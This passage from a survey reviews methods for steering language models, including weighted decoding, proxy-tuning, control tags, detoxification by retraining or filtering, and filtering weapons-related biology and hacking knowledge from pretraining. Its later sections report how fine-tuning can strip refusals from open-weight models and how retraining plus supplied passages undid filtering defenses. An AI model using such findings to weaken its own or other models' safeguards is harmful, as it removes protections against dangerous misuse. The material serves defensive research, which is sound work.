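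FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished text. Yang and Klein cut each training text at many points and gave every fragment the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns how often texts that start a certain way end up with the desired property. To save time, they used small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and scored only GPT-2's 200 most probable tokens.

One test of FUDGE used a task where planning ahead matters. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task 21%, while PPLM and plain GPT-2 never succeeded. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The word "clear" would already have fitted after seven syllables, but FUDGE produced "pretty" first,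 which put "clear" on the tenth. In a test of topic control, 74% of FUDGE's samples were on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. On a harder task, making English translations of Spanish conversations more formal, FUDGE raised a formality score only from 0.45 to 0.51.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dispensed with class scores. Their method, DExperts, uses two fine-tuned language models: an "expert" trained on the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted kind. It multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of their predictions:

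$$\tilde p(x_t) \;\propto\; p(x_t)\left(\frac{p^{+}(x_t)}{p^{-}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In terms of logits, this means adding $\alpha(z^+ - z^-)$ to the large model's logits. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities can be extreme for rare tokens. If the expert gives a token a probability of one in ten thousand and the anti-expert gives it one in a million, the ratio is 100, and an $\alpha$ of 2 squares it to 10,000. DExperts therefore considers only tokens to which the large model already assigns a reasonably high probability.

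For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained one guide on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and the other on about 160,000 toxic ones. They then used the guides to steer GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They tested on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but only 1,000 for PPLM because it was slow. The toxicity figure below is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

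| Method | Chance of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 33 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.118 | 38 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 32 |

The smallest guides removed as much toxicity as the largest, but their output was somewhat less fluent. Guides based on GPT-2 Large roughly matched GeDi after three minutes of training on one GPU with about 650 toxic comments. Most of the benefit came from the contrast, since text generated by the non-toxic expert alone still had a toxicity score of 0.464.

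Human judges saw a smaller difference in toxicity than the automatic scorer measured. They chose DExperts' continuation as less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2's. This is partly because the judges compared single continuations, and most of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts are not toxic.

### From simple attributes to human preferences

All these experiments concerned properties such as toxicity, topic and rhyme. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used weighted decoding with a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first released the work in 2023, when most of them were at Google DeepMind. A reward model scores complete answers, so they trained a prefix scorer to predict the reward a partial answer would receive if the base model finished it. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a prediction a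 value function, $V$. The method multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(\lambda V)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting.

Mudgal and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal when the gain in expected reward and the KL penalty apply to one token at a time. It only approximates the distribution wanted for complete answers. In the first section's example, the three replies have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the first two begin with the same word. The expected reward is 1/3 after that shared word and 2 after the other word. With $\lambda$ at 1, the rule gives the shared word a probability of 0.63, but the correct value is 0.66. They differ because the rule takes the exponential of the average reward, while the exact calculation averages the exponentials. The error is small here but can be larger when the same opening may lead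 to very good or very bad endings.

The researchers trained the scorer in two ways. The first, which follows FUDGE, samples a complete answer, scores it, and trains the scorer to predict that score from every fragment of the answer. They showed that this moves the scorer towards the correct value function as long as the base model generates the samples. The second, CD-Q, adjusts the estimate for each fragment to match the average estimate one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the answer.

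In the main experiments, the base model and the scorer were both versions of PaLM 2-XXS, one of Google's smallest PaLM 2 models, so the scorer was no smaller than the model it guided. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the answers. Token-by-token control improved helpfulness and harmlessness very little. Choosing among several continuations of up to 32 tokens, then repeating the choice for the next block, helped considerably more, and shorter blocks generally did worse. Best-of-n on complete answers did better than both methods.

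Part of the problem was that the scorer was inaccurate. When Mudgal and colleagues used it to predict which of two complete answers people had preferred, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it and 50% for guessing. A scorer that compares finished answers poorly is unlikely to be accurate about how a single token changes the likely quality of an answer.

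However, the method was more flexible than training. The same scorer, used block by block, worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues could also change the balance between goals while the model was running, such as by adding a length penalty when steering towards helpfulness made answers longer.

### What a small guide can pass on to a large model

Proxy-tuning is the best test of these ideas at a larger scale. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the DExperts formula, with $\alpha$ set to 1, to Meta's Llama 2 models. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, and the anti-expert was the same model before that training. The method added the difference between their logits to the logits of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Meta had also trained a 70-billion-parameter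 chat model directly, so the researchers could measure how much of that training's effect the small pair reproduced.

| Test | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate, %) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Toxic continuations (%, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, written answers (%) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
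| Misleading questions, multiple choice (%) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| Arithmetic word problems (%) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Python functions, with a code expert (%) | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |

The reported average for the first five tests is 88%, although the scores in the table give 87%. The result of 121% raises the average, which would be 83% if each result were capped at 100% of the gap. The Python test was a separate experiment in which the expert was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to write code.

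Steering worked best where training mainly changes how a model responds. An untuned model often fails to address an instruction at all, and the small pair was enough to correct that. When Liu and colleagues steered a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to misleading questions, the words that gained the most probability included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", along with words from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic answers, steering changed the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, more than twice as much as the right-hand side, which contains the result.

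A small model can also make large models follow a strict format. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter expert on arithmetic problems whose solutions ended with four hash marks and the answer. When they used this expert to steer large models, at least 99.7% of the large models' solutions ended the same way. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the problems, compared with 40.6% for the expert and 67.9% for a large model trained on the same data.

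The code results show the limit more clearly. The small code expert scored 68.9% by itself, so adding a model ten times its size gained less than two percentage points. On a second set of programming problems, from the website Stack Overflow, the steered large model scored 50.6%, which was worse than the small expert's 53.6%. Rearranging the formula helps to explain this. Proxy-tuning adds the tuned small model's logits to the difference between the untuned large and small models:

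$$z^{+} + (z_{\text{large}} - z^{-})$$

The second part represents what a model gains from size before any specialised training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this general gain helps little once the expert has specialised in code. The formula omits anything a large model would learn only by training on code itself.

Steering beat direct training only on written answers to misleading questions. The steered model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned model, but they were slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that training damages. Caution may also explain part of the difference. In a further experiment, stronger steering made answers more truthful but, beyond a low strength, also less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

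Proxy-tuning normally requires all the models to share a vocabulary, because it adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. The paper used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI to steer the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, even though the small expert scored only 51.9%. On instruction following, the steered model's win rate matched the expert's at 33.5%.

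So a weak guide can raise a stronger model's arithmetic well above its own level. Llama 3.1 probably already had much of the ability, and the guide led it to work through problems step by step. The experiment did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 for comparison, so it does not show how much more the model would have gained from ordinary training.

### The recent case for reward-guided decoding

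Researchers still publish new methods of this kind, usually because they want to change a model's behavior without retraining it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that different applications, groups of users and safety rules may each need their own training run. With a frozen model, a developer could change just the score instead. Their method, LARA, subtracts a multiple of a harm score from the helpfulness reward, using a small set of prompts to find the multiplier that keeps average harm within a chosen limit. The multiplier has a precise mathematical meaning for complete answers, but it is only a rule of thumb for individual tokens, because the exact rule would again require a sum over all possible endings.

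Chittepu and colleagues' own experiments are not encouraging for token-level control. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. As scored by the reward model used for evaluation, every token-level method made Llama's answers less harmful but also less helpful than they were without steering. Best-of-n did better than any of these methods, and a form of RLHF with a separate harm score did best overall. The strongest token-level method was CD-Q, the prefix scorer from Controlled Decoding, which scored much better when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead to training on expected future reward. One rival applied a reward model for complete answers to fragments, and another assumed that every fragment of a preferred answer was also preferable.

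*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result. Its method compares a model's token probabilities before and after training on human preferences. Among the tokens that are plausible under the trained model, it picks the one whose probability rose by the largest factor during that training.

The toy example of three replies shows why this can help. After ideal training with β at 1, their probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the second reply is the most probable even though the third has the highest reward. Dividing these by the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 removes the old model's influence and leaves only the effect of the reward. The results are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43, which put the third reply first.

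Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on six sets of preference data, and their method earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. In one test with a Llama model, it scored 2.21. The trained model scored 0.68 when it chose its most probable token each time, and best-of-2, which takes about the same computation as the method, scored 0.85. These scores come from a reward model rather than people, and the comparison with best-of-2 is little evidence of how the method would compare with best-of-n at larger values of n. The method also runs two full-sized models for every token. To avoid this extra computation, Berdoz and colleagues used the method's answers as new training data, so that the improved model could later run alone.

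### Who can change the probabilities

Proxy-tuning also let outsiders adapt a model with private weights, provided the owner shared its logits. OpenAI's API once came fairly close to this by returning the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. In 2021, DExperts used these to steer GPT-3 Ada, cutting the chance of toxic text from 0.515 to 0.111.

When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, the interface returned only five log-probabilities and could not continue a partly written answer, so answers were limited to one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, with a small expert they had trained on articles retrieved for those same questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

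Providers placed tighter restrictions on reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The "logprobs" setting returns token probabilities, and "logit_bias" lets a developer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure lists both as unsupported for reasoning models, including o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's 2025 documentation, requesting logprobs from its hosted reasoning model produced an error, though anyone who downloaded the weights could still compute them.

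These restrictions apply to customers, but the companies can still change token probabilities on their own servers. Some do so for other purposes, such as guaranteeing a format that other software can read. OpenAI's system, described in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), converts the developer's chosen format into a grammar. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and blocks the rest, which is weighted decoding with a score of 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for blocked ones.

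Format constraints avoid most of the difficulty found in GeDi and its successors, because a program can check whether an unfinished text has already broken the rules. Yang and Klein called such constraints "prefix-checkable" and mentioned an earlier poetry generator that enforced meter and rhyme this way. They noted that topic and formality can't be checked this way. Helpfulness can't be either, since an unpromising first sentence can still lead to a good answer.

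Watermarking is another use. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text hides a statistical signal in text so that a detector can recognize it as machine-written. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) describes the system, and its lead author, Sumanth Dathathri, also led the work on PPLM. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine random-looking scores for the candidate tokens, and the system favors candidates with high scores. A detector with the key checks whether a text's scores are higher than chance would produce. Google tested the system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The scores come from a simple function, so the system doesn't need a second language model or a prediction of how the text will end.

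### Verdict

Steering each token with a smaller model did not survive as an alignment technique. No public document shows a developer using GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts, a prefix scorer or proxy-tuning to train or run a widely used model in 2025 or 2026. The published experiments also give companies little reason to use these methods.

Computation was a smaller obstacle than it had been for PPLM. GeDi made GPT-2 XL about 1.6 times slower, and a pair of 7-billion-parameter guides adds roughly a fifth to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. The greater problem is that a company that can train its own model usually gets better results by doing so, and it then has no guide to run. Proxy-tuning was most attractive to people who could not train the large model, but many of them also lacked access to its logits.

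The basic operation of changing each token's probability according to a score survived in a different form. It is now used to enforce output formats, with scores set by simple rules, and to watermark text, with scores set by a secret key. These uses resemble GeDi and related methods more than they descend from them, since programs were enforcing rules on generated text before any of those methods appeared.

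## Tagging and filtering the training text

PPLM and weighted decoding add computation to every token a model writes. Changing the training text avoids this because the effect ends up in the weights. Researchers tried putting a tag in front of each text so that a user could later ask for more text of that kind, training a finished model further on clean text, and removing bad text before training started. Most of the early tests concerned toxicity, and researchers later returned to filtering for a different purpose.

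### Control codes

Researchers at Salesforce built the best-known tagged model, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code before every passage of 256 or 512 tokens to name its source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a particular Reddit community. Many web pages also began with their URL, and reviews could carry a code for their star rating. All this information came with the text, so nobody had to label it by hand.

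The training task stays the same. The code $c$ is one more thing for the model to take into account when it predicts the next token:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)$$

To use CTRL, a person writes the code first and then the opening words. Given the code for reviews and the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. Given the code for horror stories and the same opening, it wrote a passage that included screaming and a large spider.

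PPLM uses gradients to approximate $p(x \mid c)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$. CTRL learns this distribution directly, and generating text takes no more computation than usual. But the developer has to choose the codes before training, so adding a new topic would require more training, where PPLM could use a new list of words.

A code that names a text's source is also a weak guarantee of good behavior. When Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL on harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.50 with the code for general web text and 0.44 with the code for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia code made a much bigger difference when there was no prompt. When the model had half a sentence from the web to continue, those words seem to have affected its output more than the code did.

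### Further training on clean text

Gehman and colleagues also tried tags for toxicity itself. They continued training the smallest GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, each tagged toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic tag before every prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies of GPT-2 on only clean or only toxic documents, without tags. The figures are again the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

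| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on tagged text | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Training on clean text roughly halved the risk on harmless prompts, while adding tags hardly changed it. One likely reason is that the tags carried little information. Gehman and colleagues drew the tagged documents at random from a collection in which only 2.1% of documents score as toxic. If the sample was typical, about 3,000 documents had the toxic tag and 147,000 had the non-toxic tag, so GPT-2 could predict the text almost as well without using the tags. Each tag also covered a whole document, and a document that scores as toxic usually contains many harmless sentences.

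PPLM did somewhat better than training on clean text in the same study, at 0.17 and 0.49. But it was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic.

### Filtering, and the trouble with toxicity scores

Using only clean text from the start of training might help more than introducing it afterward. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), using models with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored the toxicity of documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective API and trained a separate model on the documents below each of three thresholds.

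| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Each stricter filter reduced toxicity further but had larger drawbacks. Only about 0.6% of C4 scores as toxic by the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the strictest filter removed more than a hundred documents for each one above that cutoff. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. It correctly guessed the last word of a passage 34.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model of the same size.

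A method that needed fewer resources also worked better than filtering the training text. Welbl and colleagues had a model trained on the unfiltered text write up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier accepted one. This reduced the risk of toxic output to 0.05 for harmless prompts and 0.31 for toxic ones.

It was no longer clear what scores this low measured. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the raters also found models with lower automatic scores less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, they rated far fewer as toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of these high scores were false positives.

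As a model's output becomes less toxic, a larger share of a toxicity classifier's flags are mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of the model's output is toxic, about one flag in eleven is a mistake. If the developer reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, more than two thirds of the flags are mistakes, although the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score is by then mostly removing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

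The classifier's errors are systematic. When the most strictly filtered model's continuations scored as toxic, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay". In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced such errors to classifiers' training data. Many people who label comments don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Comments that mention minorities are also more often abusive, because abusive people write about minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse.

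Xu and colleagues measured the consequences on a GPT-2 model with four detoxifiers: further training on clean comments, PPLM, GeDi, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. They tested it on harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and other harmless tweets that mention minorities. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets about minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was about 400 times as high.

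Perplexity on existing tweets can exaggerate how bad a model's own writing is, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with GPT-2's. All the methods made the output less toxic but also lowered its quality, especially for prompts in African American English, where every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Some of the overall loss of quality may come from training the detoxifiers on news-site comments and testing them on tweets, but that alone wouldn't explain the gap between the dialects.

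Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in filtered models. Filtering worsened prediction more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for African American English than for White-Aligned English. They also proved that this type of measurement can miss serious bias. Suppose a filter on finished text lets through only one in a hundred of the texts it objects to. The probability of such a text falls by a factor of 100 at most, so if it has $n$ tokens, the average loss per token rises by at most

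$$\frac{\ln 100}{n}$$

For a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.046, much smaller than the 0.25 gap between the 1.4-billion and 417-million-parameter models on C4. A filter could therefore block nearly everything about actresses while barely changing the usual measure of prediction.

### Larger models were harder to detoxify

These experiments used models of at most 1.6 billion parameters. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, extended one of the methods, further training on clean text, to 530 billion. They further trained five models of different sizes, all originally trained on the same text, in two ways. One used the cleanest 2% of a web collection, as Gehman and colleagues had done. In the other, each model generated 100,000 documents and then trained on the half that Perspective API rated cleaner.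 The figures cover harmless and toxic prompts together.

| Parameters | Before | After clean web text | After its own clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Before detoxification, models of different sizes were about equally toxic, which suggests that toxicity comes from the training text and not from model size. Training on clean web text lowered the smallest model's risk of toxic output by 20 percentage points but the largest model's by only 10, which left the largest model more toxic than the smallest.

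Wang and colleagues suggest that large models need more data or more passes over it. The experiment gives this some support, since the smallest and largest models got the same number of documents despite a 4,200-fold difference in size. Doubling the amount of self-written text lowered the largest model's toxicity from 43% to 41%. Making five passes over the original text instead of three lowered it to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63, from 6.27 before any detoxification, and average accuracy on nine other tasks fell from 64.6% to 58.8%, below that of the 8.3-billion-parameter model before detoxification. Training only small added layers, with the original weights unchanged, gave 41% with much less damage. So a fixed recipe got weaker with scale, and strengthening it for the largest model did more harm to its other abilities, but the results don't establish a limit on how far large models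 can be detoxified.

The method also depends on the classifier rating the text as clean. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, its risk rose from 59% to 61%. They think this happened because the comments still had higher toxicity scores than the other training text.

Researchers have continued to study this approach with fairly small models. *UniDetox* (2025) generated detoxifying text with GPT-2 XL and used it to train three models of about 7 billion parameters, without adjusting the method for each one. Toxicity fell in all three. Ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also reduced toxicity somewhat, so it is harder to tell how much of the benefit is specific to the detoxifying text.

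### Tags from the first day of training

Tags had only a small effect in 2020, but they worked better than filtering when Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used them throughout training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three goals were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal details such as names and email addresses, and to follow the official style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code.

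The researchers compared five ways of using these scores with ordinary training. Three matter most here:

- **Tagging** put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line. To generate text, the program started with the "good" tag.
- **Filtering** dropped documents with a poor average score and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen 3.3 billion tokens.
- **Unlikelihood training** treated good sentences normally but lowered the probability of each token in a bad sentence.

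Tagging gave the best balance between avoiding bad text and keeping the model's abilities. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and was the only method never beaten on both counts by another method in any of the three tasks. Filtering came close. It produced slightly better-styled Python than tagging and did better on a test of writing working programs. But on the main measure of lost ability, which was how far the model's predictions were from GPT-3's, filtering did worse than every other method in the personal details and Python tasks.

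In theory, tagging and filtering should give nearly the same result. If every text has a tag, a perfect model prompted with the "good" tag writes text distributed like the good part of the collection, and so does a perfect model trained only on that part. But real models have limited data, and a rude sentence can still teach them grammar, vocabulary and facts. With tagging, a model can learn all of that, and learn separately which sentences go with which tag. Filtering removes the rude sentences along with the polite ones in the same documents, so training has to repeat the text that is left.

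Unlikelihood training, which earlier researchers had used to discourage repetition, does something cruder. For each token $x_t$ in a bad sentence, it raises

$$\log\bigl(1 - p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Unlikelihood training pushes a token's logit down with a force proportional to the token's probability, so a word that the model expects with probability 0.9 gets 90 times the push of a word at 0.01. In an insult, the predictable words are often "you", "are" and "a", so the training pushes hardest against ordinary English words. That may be why this method reduced toxicity a lot but left the model very poor at guessing the last word of a passage. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic text, the unlikelihood model was by a wide margin the hardest to provoke, but it was the easiest to provoke into revealing personal details. Every method's average score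 against such searches kept getting worse through all ten rounds.

Korbak and colleagues also tested when to introduce the tags. A model trained with tags from the start produced 1.3 personal details per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when tagging began halfway through training and 2.3 when it began only for the last tenth. In this test, a model that learned to produce bad text and then had to unlearn it ended up worse than one trained with tags from the start. This is consistent with the trouble Wang and colleagues had with large models. It also makes the result of Gehman and colleagues less surprising, since they added tags only after all of GPT-2's original training.

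The experiment is less informative about how companies should train assistants, because the models were tiny, at 124 million parameters, and none of them followed instructions. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on these models, but left it out of the paper because it was not competitive with the simpler methods. Other researchers had already used it successfully on much larger models, so the comparison may have excluded the main alternative at the size where it was weakest.

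### What became of tags

At least one large commercial model was trained with tags. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, released in 2023, had control tokens for toxicity in a fraction of its pretraining text, with good results. But instructions in ordinary language replaced CTRL's codes as the more general way to tell a model what kind of text to write. A developer has to choose the codes before training and can use only those codes afterwards. A model trained to follow instructions can follow "write a sceptical review of this knife for a cooking magazine" even though nobody planned for that combination, and companies can put standing instructions in a system prompt.

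Tagged pretraining survives as a research topic, usually as one part of a larger recipe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a special tag marks potentially harmful passages. Whereas CTRL's users supply a tag to request matching text, this method steers the model away from the tag. As the model writes, a search procedure selects the wording after which the tag is least probable, using the model's predictions of the tag as a classifier.

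Maini and colleagues also filtered the text, had another model rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm, and turned others into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one example, the caption of a lynching postcard became a parent's explanation to a child. Combining these methods with the tags cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused some harmless requests. The result does not show how much of the drop came from the tags.

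Other methods add to the existing text without changing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic documents into the usual training mix and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt this kind of method because it needs no new algorithm and does not obviously require them to filter the rest of the training data.

### Filtering for dangerous knowledge

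Filtering had seemed not worth its drawbacks as a way to reduce toxicity, but it is better suited to keeping dangerous information out of models that anyone can download. Once a company releases such a model, it cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it. Users can also train the model a little further to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. If the training text never contained the dangerous information, those users have less to recover.

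In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on information related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of the documents passed this stage. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to review those from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

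A model can beat chance on the standard test of this knowledge without having the knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability outside biology.

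The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it better than models with the best defenses added after training. Those defenses had disrupted how the model processed the topic instead of keeping the information out, and further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo them. The same training did not make the filtered models any less ignorant of the topic.

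O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works here and not for toxicity because the target here is a piece of knowledge, while toxicity is a tendency. A laboratory technique is precise, only a few documents describe it, and a model is unlikely to guess it from the rest. But anyone who knows ordinary English and has seen people quarrel can produce an insult. A model also needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and refuse it. In studies by Maini and colleagues and by a separate group, models that had trained on filtered text and then learned to refuse harmful requests were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not make them consistently more resistant to retraining either.

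This is a hypothesis based on a few experiments, but the effects of filtering mistakes also support it. A filter for weapons-related biology can wrongly discard many papers and leave a chatbot just as useful to most people, whereas the toxicity filters discarded text in some people's dialects and on whole subjects of conversation.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well, and the same would presumably happen with a model that can search the web. Adding a defense after training helped with this, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Retraining for 10,000 steps is not a high barrier in itself, since it took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, but the researchers expect that finding good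 material to train on would be harder. They also tried training on documents with false biology, which brought no clear benefit and often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions.

Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security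 flaw.

The effect should be smaller here than in the biology experiments, for two reasons. First, breaking into a computer system takes much the same skill as writing and debugging software, which Moonshot was trying to improve. No filter can remove the documents that teach that skill without ruining the model as a programmer. Second, the removal may have come late. Maier describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, with most of the changes made after pretraining. If so, the base had probably already been trained on any material about cyberattacks in its original training text, and we can learn little from K3.1 Pro about how a large model would turn out if that material had been missing from the start.

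### Verdicts

Tagging did not survive. PaLM 2 shows that it could work in a commercial model, but no public document describes control codes or quality tags in the training of a widely used model in 2025 or 2026. This lack of documentation is weaker evidence than it was for PPLM, because tags in the training text may leave no visible trace in the finished model. Further training on clean text did not survive as a detoxification method either, and recent work on it is again confined to research models.

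Filtering survived scaling. OpenAI describes using it for GPT-5.5, and O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta and Anthropic among the other developers that mention filtering harmful material out of pretraining text. In the documents they list, no developer explains precisely what it removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. The best public evidence for filtering therefore comes from a 6.9-billion-parameter research model and concerns biology, while the companies that filter text for their largest models have published almost nothing that shows how well it works on those models.

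## Prompts, and training a model to behave as if prompted

A prompt works on a finished model, unlike filtering and tagging, which take effect only through training. If the prompt is the start of a transcript in which an assistant gives helpful answers, a base model will probably continue it with more helpful answers.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a prompt of about 4,600 words on base models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained on 400 billion tokens. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations shows the assistant turning down a harmful request. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote the prompt quickly and before anyone had designed the tests, so they could not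 have tuned it to the tests.

### Why small models gave the wrong answer

One test used about 200 pairs of answers, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. A model got a pair right if the question raised the probability of the better answer by a larger factor than it raised the probability of the worse answer. Scores were higher with the prompt and rose faster with model size. Even harmlessness scores improved, although the prompt had no examples of refusing.

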